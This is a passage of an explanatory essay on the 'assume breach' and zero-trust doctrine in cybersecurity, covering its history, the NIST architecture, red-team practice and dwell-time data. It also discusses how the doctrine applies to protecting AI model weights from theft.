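# The assume-breach doctrine in cybersecurity and its application to AI strategy

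## What does "assume breach" mean?

"Assume breach" is the computer security principle that an organisation should design and run its systems as if an attacker were already inside them. Defenders still try to keep attackers out, but they also limit how far an intruder can get, watch for signs of intrusion, and practise removing intruders. This is now standard advice from US government agencies and large software companies.

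The premise is also relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI models, because each model is essentially a file that an intruder could copy. Applying it to them takes some care, since people use "breach" to mean either an intruder getting into a system or the protected asset leaving it.

### Perimeter security and its weakness

The older approach, perimeter security, guards the boundary of an organisation's network, usually with firewalls, which filter traffic between the internal network and the internet. Defenders check people and machines on the way in and then largely trust them. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a reference text from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares this to an airport, where passengers, staff and crew pass one security checkpoint and are then trusted equally in the boarding area, without further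 checks.

An intruder who gets past the checkpoint therefore meets little resistance. Rose and colleagues call lateral movement, an intruder's progress from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, "unhindered" once an attacker has crossed the perimeter. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps secure American military and intelligence networks, describes the usual sequence in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021). The attacker takes over one user's device through malicious code from the internet, uses that person's login, lists what else is on the network, gains higher privileges, and moves from machine to machine until they can reach large stores of data. The perimeter has also become hard to locate, because staff work from home on their own devices and company data sits on cloud providers' computers.

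A 2013 theft from the American retailer Target followed this pattern. Criminals obtained login details from a heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to Target's corporate network so that it could monitor temperatures and energy use. That part of the network was not adequately separated from the tills, and the criminals went on to steal the details of about 40 million payment cards. The NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) attributes the theft to this lack of separation. The judgement was made after the fact and rests on press reports and a Senate committee's analysis, but the thieves' route is hard to explain any other way.

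### Two definitions

The NSA defines assume breach as operating and defending resources "with the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) keeps this definition almost word for word. Under this assumption, defenders must deny every access request unless a rule allows it, and they must log and inspect configuration changes, resource use and network traffic.

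Microsoft treats applications, services, identities and networks, including its own, as "insecure and already compromised". The NSA's wording concerns where the adversary is and Microsoft's concerns which components deserve trust, but the two are nearly equivalent in practice, since a defender who cannot tell which component the intruder controls has no grounds for trusting any of them. Both organisations present assume breach as one principle of zero trust, a design that checks each request for access and grants none based on network location. The adversary can also be an insider, and one NSA example covers both a hijacked device and an authorised employee with bad intentions.

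### One small network, flat and then segmented

A hypothetical company makes pumps. It has 60 laptops, a mail server, a customer database, a payroll server and a design server, which holds drawings a competitor would pay for. The network is flat, meaning any machine can open a connection to any other. A sales clerk opens a malicious attachment that gives an attacker control of her laptop. From there the attacker finds an administrator's password left in a shared folder, logs in to the design server and copies the drawings. The company's technician notices the odd traffic two weeks later.

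Blast radius is how much an attacker can reach or damage from one compromised point. Here the compromised point is a clerk's laptop and the blast radius is the whole company. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its detection, in this case 14 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the same median for 2025 for intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, up from 11 days a year earlier. For espionage cases the median was 122 days. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovered, so the true medians are probably higher.

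Now the company rebuilds the network with segmentation, dividing it into sections and controlling the traffic between them. Sales, engineering and finance each get their own section, which the NSA calls macro segmentation. The company also separates machines within each department (micro segmentation), so that one sales laptop cannot connect to another. It also adopts least privilege, which means each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The clerk's login now opens only her mail and the customer records, and an engineer's login opens only the drawings for that engineer's project. Administrators receive their powers for an hour at a time. Microsoft similarly limits its own operators' accounts by time, scope and approved actions, so that someone who hijacks one cannot do damage without taking further steps.

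The clerk opens the same attachment. The attacker takes over her laptop as before and can still read the customer records, but can't reach the drawings. An attempt to contact the design server fails and is logged. Because no sales laptop has a reason to contact that server, the technician gets a clear alarm the same afternoon. Segmentation has reduced the blast radius, and it has also shortened the dwell time, because strange behaviour is easier to spot on a network that blocks most connections.

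Segmentation has not made the drawings safe. If the attachment had gone to an engineer, the attacker would have gained access to that engineer's project, since no design can remove access that a job needs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which guides civilian federal agencies, accordingly recommends small segments as a supplement to other defences in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025).

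Solorigate, Microsoft's name for the campaign that spread through tampered updates to SolarWinds software, resembled the second version of the story. According to Microsoft's *Using Zero Trust principles to protect against sophisticated attacks like Solorigate* (2021), the attackers exploited over-broad permissions and abandoned accounts, while customers with strict least-privilege policies protected their key resources even after the attackers had got in. Microsoft sells tools for enforcing such policies, so its account is better evidence that least privilege can limit a breach than of how often it does.

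### A forecast, a design rule and a budget claim

People who invoke assume breach may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

One is a forecast that attackers will get in. The NSA calls a breach inevitable or likely to have occurred already, and Microsoft treats major security events as a matter of when. A forecast can be wrong, and people can check it only if it covers a specific period. If the pump maker has a 60% chance of an intrusion each year, independent of other years, its chance of at least one intrusion in five years is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Calling a breach "inevitable" would then be fair over five years but an exaggeration over the next twelve months.

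The stronger forecast, that an intruder is inside right now, is harder to test because it assumes nobody has detected the intruder. Kutscher reports that attackers using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. For an organisation facing that sort of attacker, logs that show no intrusion are weak evidence that no intruder is present.

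The design rule is to build as if an intruder were inside, whether or not the forecast of a breach is true. Architects likewise fit fire doors in buildings that will probably never burn. Rose and colleagues ask that every asset on a network act as if an attacker were present, and Microsoft (2019) adopts the rule "despite the confidence" it has in its protections. The rule is worth following if an intruder who could move freely would do a lot of damage, the chance of an intrusion is more than negligible, and the internal barriers cost less than the damage they would prevent. CISA combines the forecast and the rule in one sentence, presuming that breaches will occur, that networks are already compromised, and that the design must minimise the damage.

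On budgets, Microsoft (2016) suggested that customers consider putting more of their resources into detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets, and relatively less into preventing attacks. Whether an organisation should do this depends on where its next dollar would do the most good. The NSA observes that most networks invest mainly in the perimeter. If so, the first dollars spent inside the network probably improve security more than further dollars spent on the perimeter, but this advantage shrinks as spending becomes more balanced. Neither Microsoft nor the NSA recommends giving up on prevention. Microsoft calls the older emphasis "prevent breach" but still describes prevention as a critical part of any organisation's operations, and the NSA describes the zero-trust mindset as augmenting perimeter security.

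### Entry, loss and harm

Entry is an intruder gaining access to a system. Loss is the intruder copying the protected asset out of it, and exfiltration is the general term for moving data out without authorisation. The pump maker's flat network suffered both. Its segmented network suffered entry, and the drawings stayed where they were. Keeping the two events apart allows a simple calculation:

expected harm = chance of entry × chance of loss given entry × harm given loss

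Suppose that over a year the pump maker's chance of entry is 0.6, the chance that an intruder who gets in will get the drawings out is 0.5, and the harm if that happens is 100 units. The expected harm is 30. Better mail filtering that halves the chance of entry would reduce it to 15, as would segmentation that halves the chance that an intruder gets the drawings out.

| Case | Chance of entry | Chance of loss given entry | Harm given loss | Expected harm |
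|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 |
| Halve the chance of entry | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 |
| Halve the chance of loss given entry | 0.6 | 0.25 | 100 | 15 |
| Assume entry | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Assume entry, then halve the chance of loss | 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 25 |
| Assume loss | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Assume loss, then halve the harm | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Cutting any factor of a product by a given proportion cuts the product by the same proportion, so the arithmetic alone doesn't support the budget claim. A defender also has to know how much each halving would cost.

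Network defenders who assume breach set the chance of entry to 1 and work on reducing the chance of loss given entry. The 1 is a working assumption that keeps their attention on the inside of the network. If it is mistaken for an estimate, mail filters appear worthless, because no filter can lower a chance of entry fixed at 1. A company deciding how much to spend on filters has to go back to the estimated chance of entry, 0.6.

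The formula leaves out harm done without copying data. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, can do great harm this way, and it would need a separate term. One measure can also affect two parts of the formula. Strong authentication, for example, makes it harder to steal a login and harder to use a stolen one. A malicious employee already has access, so the chance of entry is 1 without any assumption.

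For an AI company, the equivalent of the drawings is the model weights, the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using very large amounts of data. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes a lot of money, many specialised chips and scarce expertise. The finished weights are stored in a file, and a trillion of them at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without paying for the training, and the developer can no longer monitor their use or shut off their account. Copying leaves the original intact, so the developer may not notice the theft, and removing the intruder from its network does not recover the copy.

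Applied to model weights, "assume breach" could mean either of two strategies. A laboratory that assumes entry does what the pump maker did, and works to stop an intruder who is already inside from getting the weights out. A strategy that assumes stolen weights also sets the chance of loss given entry to 1, so it can only reduce the harm given loss, which depends on what the thief can do with the model, how soon, and how well everyone else has prepared. Locking down the weights is the main expense for a laboratory that assumes entry, but it has no value in a plan that assumes loss, for the same reason that the mail filter had none. A government that plans for stolen weights therefore needs to keep its real estimates of entry and loss separate from the plan's assumptions, or it will decide not to pay for the protection that might prevent the theft.

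## How did planning for a breach become standard practice?

Zero trust and assume breach began as separate ideas. Proponents of zero trust argued that a machine's place on a network was a poor reason to trust it with access. Assume breach came from security managers and intelligence officials who expected some attackers to get in unnoticed and thought networks should be run accordingly. Both ideas were public by the end of 2010, but it took another decade and two highly publicized intrusions into the US government for them to become federal policy.

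### Arguments against the perimeter, 2004 to 2010

The US Defense Department and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, published an early strategy called "black core", which Rose and colleagues put first in their short history of zero trust. In military communications, "black" means encrypted. If every message crosses the network encrypted, defenders can concentrate on securing each exchange without having to trust all the cables and machines in between.

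Rose and colleagues do not say when the term "black core" originated. Masahiro, a contributor to the online forum of ISC2, a body that certifies security professionals, looked for the original document and found the term in a 2007 Defense Department paper. A 2001 paper on the same military network did not use it. Zscaler also gives 2007 in *Why tell the story of zero trust?* and says the model struggled to gain traction. The Jericho Forum therefore probably made the argument in public first, though defence staff may already have been working on the idea privately.

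In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security managers, began arguing for de-perimeterisation, meaning that companies should stop relying on one boundary and protect the data and machines themselves. TechTarget's *The history and evolution of zero-trust security* credits the term to Paul Simmonds, a member who gave a presentation that year with a banner reading "So much for the corporate perimeter". He said that people had once been either staff or non-staff, and that companies had made no external connections. The Forum proposed several layers of control, including encryption and authentication at the level of the data. Simmonds described a set of solutions that companies could choose from and combine, and called it defence in depth.

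This argument would apply even to a company that nobody had ever attacked, because ordinary business had already blurred the line between insiders and outsiders. According to Zscaler, the Forum declared de-perimeterisation a "fact" in 2013 and disbanded. This was a fair description of corporate boundaries, but it was premature if it meant that organisations had redesigned their defences. The US government's personnel office still relied on its perimeter in 2015.

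Google had a more direct reason to change. In 2009 intruders broke into its corporate systems in a campaign now known as Operation Aurora, and in January 2010 the company disclosed that they had stolen intellectual property. Zscaler says that Google founded BeyondCorp in 2009, after Aurora. BeyondCorp redesigned how Google's staff reach internal systems, making access depend on the user and the device. Zscaler sells zero-trust services and its chronology is brief, so the exact year is open to doubt. The order of events is plausible, though, because a theft makes it easier to justify the expense of rebuilding access for an entire workforce.

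In September 2010, John Kindervag, an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, gave the access argument its lasting name, "zero trust". Rose and colleagues credit him with coining the term, while TechTarget says only that he popularised it. In *14 Years of Zero Trust*, Kindervag says he began his career installing firewalls in the 1980s and already wondered why companies had strong security only at the edge of the network. He compares the usual practice to finding a stranger in your house taking a beer from the fridge and responding by making up the guest bedroom.

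The stranger in that comparison is already in the house, so Kindervag's thinking overlapped with assume breach from the start. He says he designed the model to stop breaches from spreading. His remedy was to remove trust from the network's design, and he said less about what defenders should do day to day once they believed an intruder was present. He wrote this account fourteen years later for Illumio, a company that sells segmentation tools, so it is better evidence of his motives than of his influence. He is modest about that influence, saying that the security industry was sceptical and uptake was slow.

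### The NSA says it in public

On 16 December 2010, Debora Plunkett, head of the NSA directorate responsible for protecting national security information, told a forum that the government had to build its systems assuming that adversaries would get in. "The most sophisticated adversaries are going to go unnoticed on our networks," she said, as Fox News reported. She concluded that nobody could trust a system's components, since an adversary might already have compromised some of them. She said the NSA no longer thought of its task as achieving "security". It aimed to keep systems available and their contents intact, audited them for intrusions, and was developing sensors to detect threats inside its infrastructure.

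Simmonds had argued that the boundary no longer matched the way companies worked. Plunkett argued that defenders would miss the best attackers even on networks the NSA guarded. Neither better boundaries nor waiting for an alarm would solve that problem.

Mike McConnell, who had directed the NSA in the 1990s, made a stronger claim at the same forum. He said a third-party inspection of major computer systems had found that an adversary had penetrated every one of consequence and could then "bleed all the information at will". Plunkett had spoken only of entry. Fox News quoted McConnell without identifying the inspectors or the systems, so outsiders cannot check the claim. By then McConnell also led the intelligence business of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that stood to gain from government worry about intrusions.

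When Plunkett made these remarks, WikiLeaks had begun releasing a cache of 250,000 American diplomatic cables, and officials had publicly focused on an Army private, now known as Chelsea Manning, as the source. Plunkett declined to discuss the case, but Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, linked the remarks to the leak the next day. He wrote that anyone with physical access to the secure network could read the State Department's messages, so a soldier at a forward base in Iraq could read cables about Russia. Intrusion monitoring would probably not have caught the copying, because Manning was an authorised user. Rash proposed segmenting the network.

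He also recorded why the government had not done so. The military and the State Department had opened up access on purpose, because formal requests for information could take weeks. Segmentation would have limited the leak, but it would also have brought back some of that delay. This drawback is easy to overlook because histories of assume breach usually focus on the intrusions the doctrine might have contained.

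Rash thought Plunkett's statement "wasn't exactly a revelation", since good security had always assumed some breaches. A writer at Securosis, a security research firm, understood the strategy as compartmentalisation and recovery, and found the thought of planning the reorganisation "mind-boggling". The two reactions are compatible, because specialists had known the principle for some time but few had worked out what an organisation would have to do to follow it literally.

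The phrase is older than Plunkett's speech. By June 2008 at least one security manager was writing publicly about "assuming the breach" and asking how to secure a network when attackers already control its servers. In *Assume Breach*, Pompon (2016) calls the underlying concept as old as the history of warfare and defensive engineering. The evidence does not support naming an inventor. Plunkett's contribution was to say publicly, on behalf of the agency that guards America's most sensitive networks, that it could not count on keeping intruders out.

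Other people close to the intelligence agencies repeated the message over the next two years. In *America the Vulnerable*, Joel Brenner (2011), a former NSA inspector general, compared the exposure of data to gravity, which people can do little about and must learn to live with while limiting the damage. In 2012 Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, told his audience to accept that "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in". That quotation is second-hand, from O'Reilly's *Assume breach*, a chapter in a cybersecurity textbook. According to the chapter, many people did not understand what he meant.

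Hayden's remark is bolder than Plunkett's and gives only a forecast, whereas she used hers to support a design rule. His forecast may be close to right for the most capable intelligence services, but it does not hold for every attacker and every network, because defenders do turn many attackers away.

Carr (2012), in *Assumption of Breach*, shows the idea moving from speeches into planning. Jeffrey Carr, a security author, had attended a closed, congressionally mandated meeting where a dozen or more experts discussed research priorities for the US intelligence agencies over the next ten years. One of a handful of ideas to survive the discussion was to stop concentrating on keeping attackers out and assume they were already inside, which government circles called "Assumption of Breach". Carr thought the key tactics were getting better intelligence about threats and stopping critical data from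 leaving the network. In the terms used earlier, the second lowers the chance of loss given entry. He added that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was advocating the strategy and that start-ups were building whole businesses on it.

Plunkett, McConnell, Brenner and Hayden had all held senior posts at the NSA, and Carr cited Plunkett, so much of the apparent consensus was one agency's view. The NSA did have unusual grounds for that view, because it also intercepts foreign communications and probably knew from its own work how hard it is to keep out a determined intruder. But none of these people published figures that would have let an ordinary company estimate its own chance of a breach.

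### Microsoft changes its emphasis

Microsoft turned the idea into a commercial practice. John Walton, who managed security for the company's Office 365 service, described the change at a security conference in Sydney. According to the iTnews article *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, he said that attackers had moved from hacktivism, or politically motivated hacking, towards sophisticated insider attacks, and that organisations needed to move from "prevent breach" to "assume breach". His own team had been spending most of its money on prevention, and he realised he had to rethink how he would manage an incident, which he called a "mindset shift".

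Walton's staff began with tabletop exercises, in which people from across the business talked through possible attacks. They then had a red team attack the live infrastructure while a blue team defended it. Afterwards, the red team could tell senior managers how it had broken in, how long it had stayed and what it could have taken. Microsoft did not use real customer data in these exercises, but they still helped managers picture an abstract risk. Walton counted this as a business benefit. It may also be the most practical reason minds changed inside the company, since managers could hardly deny that an intrusion was possible once the red team had carried one out.

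On 11 November 2014 Microsoft published a white paper on red teaming in its cloud services. In the announcement, *Red Teaming* (2014), Microsoft told customers that the practices had been in place "for many years" without most of them knowing. The white paper therefore marks when Microsoft began to advertise assume breach, which it had been practicing since some earlier, unspecified date.

Microsoft says the strategy "wasn't born from an actual breach of any Microsoft enterprise or cloud services" and that it had noticed many other organisations suffering breaches despite all their attempts at prevention. This is plausible and fits what Walton said in Sydney, but Microsoft had an obvious reason to say it to customers who were deciding whether to trust its cloud. The wording is also narrow, because it covers only enterprise and cloud services. Intruders did get into Microsoft's own systems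 after it adopted the strategy, which bears on how well the practice works but doesn't explain its origin.

In February 2016 Microsoft released an updated white paper and appealed more directly to its customers' budgets. It reasoned that a customer's systems might be at risk of a breach the customer knew nothing about, and that planning for this leads to "a completely different mindset". Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* article instead pointed to the news, saying that readers could open any newspaper and find the "breach of the day".

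Frequent headlines are a weak basis for an estimate, since newspapers don't report the companies that nobody broke into. The headlines were still persuasive, but they depended on victims admitting what had happened. Shostack made this point in *The Breach Trilogy*, after hearing people recommend assume breach "for several years". Many had taken the advice, he wrote, yet organisations were still taking months to detect intrusions. He expected a phase of "confirm breach" to follow, in which organisations would stop hiding incidents, and then a phase of "discuss breach", in which they would compare causes and the defences that had worked. He knew of one organisation that had banned the word "breach" so that it would not have to report any. Such secrecy left defenders with few cases to learn from.

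### From advice to federal policy

The government published a detailed account of one such case. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had stolen data on millions of people. Kindervag puts the theft at 22 million records, including security-clearance information and fingerprints, and attributes it to the Chinese government. He says OPM had relied on its perimeter, and once attackers got through, they moved easily to the most valuable data. The investigators who reported on the breach recommended a zero-trust model for every federal agency. Kindervag counts this as the first turning point for his idea, five years after he published it.

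After the theft, OPM could reset passwords but could not replace anyone's fingerprints. The case may have been influential partly because no improvement to the network would undo that loss.

Rose and colleagues say that the federal government had already been urging agencies towards zero-trust principles for more than a decade, through programmes for managing identities, internet connections and the monitoring of devices. The technology of the time held these programmes back. Agencies' systems could not yet evaluate each request for access as it arrived, so agencies wrote fixed rules and enforced them at a few large choke points. An agency that agreed with Simmonds's colleagues about the problem in 2004 would have struggled to buy a solution, so the slow uptake that Kindervag blames on outdated thinking also had a technical cause.

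NIST, the standards institute, released a first draft of *Zero Trust Architecture*, by Rose and colleagues, on 23 September 2019, a second in February 2020 and the final text in August 2020. Rose and colleagues wrote that zero-trust models "assume that an attacker is present in the environment". The official access architecture now rested on the premise Plunkett had stated ten years earlier. They expected most organisations to run zero-trust and perimeter defences side by side while gradually replacing older systems, and did not ask agencies to start over.

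The SolarWinds campaign came to light four months later and made the argument for this combination urgent. Writing about the campaign on 19 January 2021, Microsoft listed three principles of zero trust: verify explicitly, grant the least access needed, and assume breach. It described the third as building systems and processes on the assumption that "a breach has already happened or soon will". Microsoft had long used assume breach as the name for its practice of attack exercises and incident response, but here it became one part of a design for controlling access. The NSA published its own zero-trust guidance the following month, ten years and two months after Plunkett's speech, and also named assume breach as a principle.

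An organisation can still adopt one idea without the other. A company could check every access request but never search its network for intruders, so someone using a stolen but valid login might go unnoticed for months. Another could employ excellent investigators but keep a flat network. Combining the ideas made practical sense because strict access rules give investigators clearer alarms, as they did at the pump maker, and investigators find mistakes in the rules.

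Joining them also brought both meanings of "breach" into one doctrine. Rose and colleagues use the word for the loss of data, which they aim to prevent by assuming that an attacker is already present. Anyone who cites the federal doctrine to support planning for stolen model weights is therefore relying on a premise that is not part of it.

President Biden turned the guidance into an obligation. In May 2021 he signed Executive Order 14028, which told the government to "advance toward Zero Trust Architecture", and which Kindervag describes as a response to SolarWinds. The main steps were these:

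| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | NIST | Published the final *Zero Trust Architecture* |
| February 2021 | NSA | Published guidance naming assume breach as a principle of zero trust |
| May 2021 | President Biden | Ordered federal agencies to adopt zero-trust architecture |
| January 2022 | President Biden | Applied the order's requirements to military, intelligence and other national security systems through National Security Memorandum 8 |
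| January 2022 | White House budget office | Issued the federal zero-trust strategy, with goals for civilian agencies to meet by the end of the 2024 fiscal year |
| October 2022 | Defense Department | Issued its own zero-trust strategy |
| January 2026 | NSA | Began publishing step-by-step implementation guidelines |

The NSA's January 2026 guidelines show how far policy was ahead of practice. The Defense Department's strategy contains 152 activities, which the NSA sorted into five phases. The guidelines cover the first three phases, whose 91 activities lead to what the department calls the target level. The other 61 activities belong to an advanced level, for which the NSA says it may write guidelines later.

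In the opening phase, which has 14 activities, an organisation identifies its users, devices, applications and data. The NSA was still explaining how to take that inventory more than four and a half years after the executive order. This suggests that many agencies still needed help with the first phase, though some may have done the work without waiting for instructions. Assume breach had become standard advice, and federal agencies were under orders to follow it, but their networks did not yet fully reflect it.

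## How does the practice work inside a network, and how well does it work?

On a working network, software checks each request for access, and staff look for the intruders who get through anyway and rehearse removing them.

### One request for access

NIST's zero-trust architecture uses three components to handle each access request. The policy engine decides whether to grant the request. The policy administrator carries out that decision by setting up or shutting down the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the user and the resource and allows a connection only when the policy administrator instructs it to.

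Suppose a payroll clerk at the pump maker wants to open the staff database from her company laptop.

1. A small program on the laptop picks up the request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The administrator passes it to the policy engine.
3. The engine runs its trust algorithm, the procedure that turns information about the request into a yes or a no, and logs the result.
4. If the answer is yes, the administrator sends the laptop and the gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as a key for this session.
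5. The laptop and the gateway connect, and encrypted data flows between them.
6. The administrator closes the connection when the clerk finishes, the session times out, she fails to prove her identity again, or a security alert arrives.

The approval covers only this database. If the clerk then asks for the design drawings, the process starts again and the engine denies the request. The database accepts connections only through its gateway, so an intruder scanning the network may not find it.

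The trust algorithm draws on five kinds of information: the request itself, the user's privileges and past behaviour, the condition of the device, the requirements of the resource, and reports of current threats. Organisations choose how to combine them. They can use a checklist, where failing any item means refusal, or a score. The pump maker might give 40 points for a strong login, 40 for a healthy company laptop and 20 for a familiar time and place, and require 70 for the staff database. The clerk at her desk scores 100. If her laptop lacks the latest update and loses 20 points, she still gets in with 80, whereas a checklist that included updates would have refused her. A thief who has captured her login but works from his own machine abroad scores 40 and is refused. Scoring is less likely to lock staff out over a small fault, but it also lets an attacker make up for a weakness in one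 area with strength in another.

The algorithm can also evaluate each request alone or against earlier ones. NIST gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. An algorithm that uses this history can raise an alert if the same account suddenly opens more than 100, while one that treats each request separately may not detect the change, since the officer is entitled to see every record. But a patient thief could stay within the normal pattern. At 25 records a day, copying 2,000 would take 80 working days, or about 112 calendar days, slightly less than the 122-day median dwell time that Mandiant found for espionage in 2025.

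All this checking has drawbacks. NIST expects an initial "tuning" phase in which the system refuses some legitimate requests, and it warns that asking people to log in repeatedly makes systems hard to use. No connection opens without the engine and administrator, so work stops if they fail, and an intruder who controls the administrator can open resources that the rules forbid.

### Stolen logins, hijacked laptops and poisoned updates

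The NSA reasons through three example attacks to illustrate what this design achieves. The examples are not test results, and they assume a mature system, which many organisations do not have.

In the simplest case, an attacker steals an employee's login and tries it from another machine. On a traditional network, the login is often enough to get in. Under zero trust, the system refuses the request because the machine is not an approved device, and it logs the attempt. This stops the attack unless the attacker can also imitate or take over an approved device.

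If the attacker takes over the employee's laptop, or is the employee, the system identifies the right person on the right machine. It can then only limit the damage, and the NSA concedes that "a level of compromise occurs". Segmentation and least privilege limit the damage as they did at the pump maker. Encryption and digital rights management, which controls what people may do with a file after opening it, can restrict the attacker further. Monitoring may pick up unusual behaviour.

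In the last case, as in the SolarWinds attack, the attacker hides malicious code in a product that the organisation buys and keeps up to date. The malicious update still arrives, because it comes from an approved supplier through the approved channel, but the design limits which data the product can read and which machines it can contact. Malicious code usually has to contact its operators for instructions, and a rule that refuses every unlisted connection would probably block that contact. This protection is strongest for products that need few connections. Software that manages the whole network needs many, and an attacker who takes it over can use them.

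NIST, unlike the NSA, concludes that if a stolen account opens only what its owner needs, attackers will concentrate on the accounts that can open what they want. Least privilege therefore leaves fewer people worth attacking but makes each of them a more attractive target. A defender can give these people better-protected machines and watch their accounts more closely, which would be too expensive to do for the whole staff.

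The NSA also warns that defenders may tire of refusing requests by default and "always assuming a breach is occurring". Regular exercises are one way to keep up the effort and measure whether it works.

### Practising on live systems

Microsoft employs full-time red teams for its cloud platform and its office software. They attack the live systems using the techniques of real adversaries, without warning the engineers and operators who run those systems. They practise stealing data, using either Microsoft's own data or fake data.

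The blue team is always on call and does not know when an attack will come or who is behind it. It treats every attack as real until it can trace it to the red team. It collects evidence, recognises signs of intrusion in it, alerts the engineers, works out how far the intruder has got, and plans and carries out the eviction. iTnews reports that if the blue team has noticed nothing after a certain time, the red team deliberately triggers a response, so the responders get practice even when detection has failed.

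Afterwards each side tells the other everything it did or found. Walton, the Office 365 security manager, said his first priority was to fix the gaps between what the red team had attacked and what the blue team had discovered. Between the larger exercises, Microsoft also runs an automated tool that repeats a growing set of known attacks, so the blue team can check that its alarms still work.

Walton's teams measured the mean time the red team needed to take control, the mean time to detect an intrusion, and the mean time to recover from it. They called the first "mean time to pwnage", after the hacker slang "to pwn", meaning to defeat or take over. Walton thought recovery should take hours, or days at most, and that a team measuring it in months had failed.

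A red team tests only the attacks it thinks of and has permission to try. Because its members are paid to break in, Microsoft checks their backgrounds and records what they do. Still, an exercise gives a company evidence about its defences before a real attacker does. In an advisory about one of its own red-team assessments, CISA (2023) recommended continuous testing even for organisations with mature security.

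### The time condition

Walton said the goal was to slow the attackers down and speed up the response. Put as a condition, the defender protects the asset if

time to detect + time to contain < time for the intruder to reach the asset

Containing an intruder means cutting off their access, and it usually comes before full recovery. Suppose an intruder needs 20 hours to get from a clerk's laptop to the pump maker's drawings. If the defenders take 30 hours to notice and 4 to cut the intruder off, they finish after 34 hours, 14 hours too late. If they notice after 12 hours, they finish after 16, with 4 hours to spare.

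| Situation | Detect | Contain | Total | Intruder needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection | 30 hours | 4 hours | 34 hours | 20 hours | Drawings reached |
| Faster detection | 12 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 20 hours | Intruder stopped |
| Slow detection, stronger internal barriers | 30 hours | 4 hours | 34 hours | 40 hours | Intruder stopped |

As the last row shows, a defender can also win by delaying the intruder. Barriers and monitoring are partial substitutes, so a company should buy whichever gains the defender an hour at lower cost.

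The averages that Walton's teams collected can mislead. Suppose the defenders notice half of all intrusions after 4 hours and the other half after 20. The mean is 12 hours, as in the successful case above, but in the slower half the defenders finish after 24 hours, when the intruder has already reached the drawings. A company with a good average could therefore lose its drawings in half of all intrusions, so it should check how often its defenders finish before the intruder reaches them.

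Most of the investments Walton listed improve one side of the inequality:

| Investment | What it does | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid patching | Closes known software flaws quickly | Slows the intruder |
| Just-in-time access | Gives administrators their powers only while a task requires them | Slows the intruder |
| Rolling secrets | Replaces passwords and certificates regularly, so stolen ones stop working | Slows the intruder |
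| Central monitoring | Brings records from many systems together | Speeds up detection |
| Dynamic isolation | Cuts off a suspect machine while the rest keep running | Speeds up containment |
| Automatic recovery | Restores systems without waiting for staff | Speeds up recovery |

Containing an intruder too early can backfire. Walton said attackers notice when defenders start to respond, and may then plant more back doors or leave and return later. Waiting lets defenders learn how far the intruder has spread, but it also gives the intruder more time. The condition therefore applies to complete containment, and closing one of an intruder's three ways in does not meet it.

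### Dwell time since 2015

Mandiant has the longest public record of how quickly intrusions are detected. The median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to a news article reposted by Fixed Intel. It has recently risen to 14 days, but most of the improvement since 2015 remains.

The fall in the median is consistent with the doctrine working, but it has other possible causes. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves to their victims, so a growing share of ransomware cases would shorten the median even if defenders had not improved. The companies that hire Mandiant are also not a random sample, and their mix may have changed.

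A better sign is who discovers the intrusion. According to Kutscher, victims detected it themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told the victim in another 34%. This suggests that internal monitoring is improving, though about half of these organisations still did not find the intruder first.

Dwell time rose even though detection by victims improved in the same year. Mandiant (2026) traces the rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in edge devices such as routers and the machines that handle remote connections. These devices usually lack the monitoring software that runs on laptops and servers. Kutscher adds that an intruder on such a device can capture passwords and sensitive data as they pass through, without moving deeper into the network. This defeats two of the doctrine's main tools, because segmentation works by obstructing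 lateral movement and most alarms are on machines the intruder never touches.

Dwell time doesn't show whether defenders acted in time, because it leaves out how long each intruder needed. But it suggests that the assumptions about the hypothetical defenders above were optimistic. They had to notice the intruder within 16 hours to have any chance, and the 2025 median of 14 days is 21 times as long. An organisation with an ordinary record of detection should expect a capable intruder to reach whatever the first compromised account can lead to, so its protection depends mainly on the barriers.

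### Two intrusions into Microsoft

Microsoft had practised assume breach for years and recommended it to customers, so the intrusions it suffered in 2023 and 2024 are a hard test of the doctrine. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, covers the 2023 intrusion in detail in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

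In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which has ties to the Chinese government, began reading other people's email on Microsoft's servers. It had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft uses to prove that a user has logged in, and could use it to forge that proof for other people. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made its email service for organisations accept it too. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

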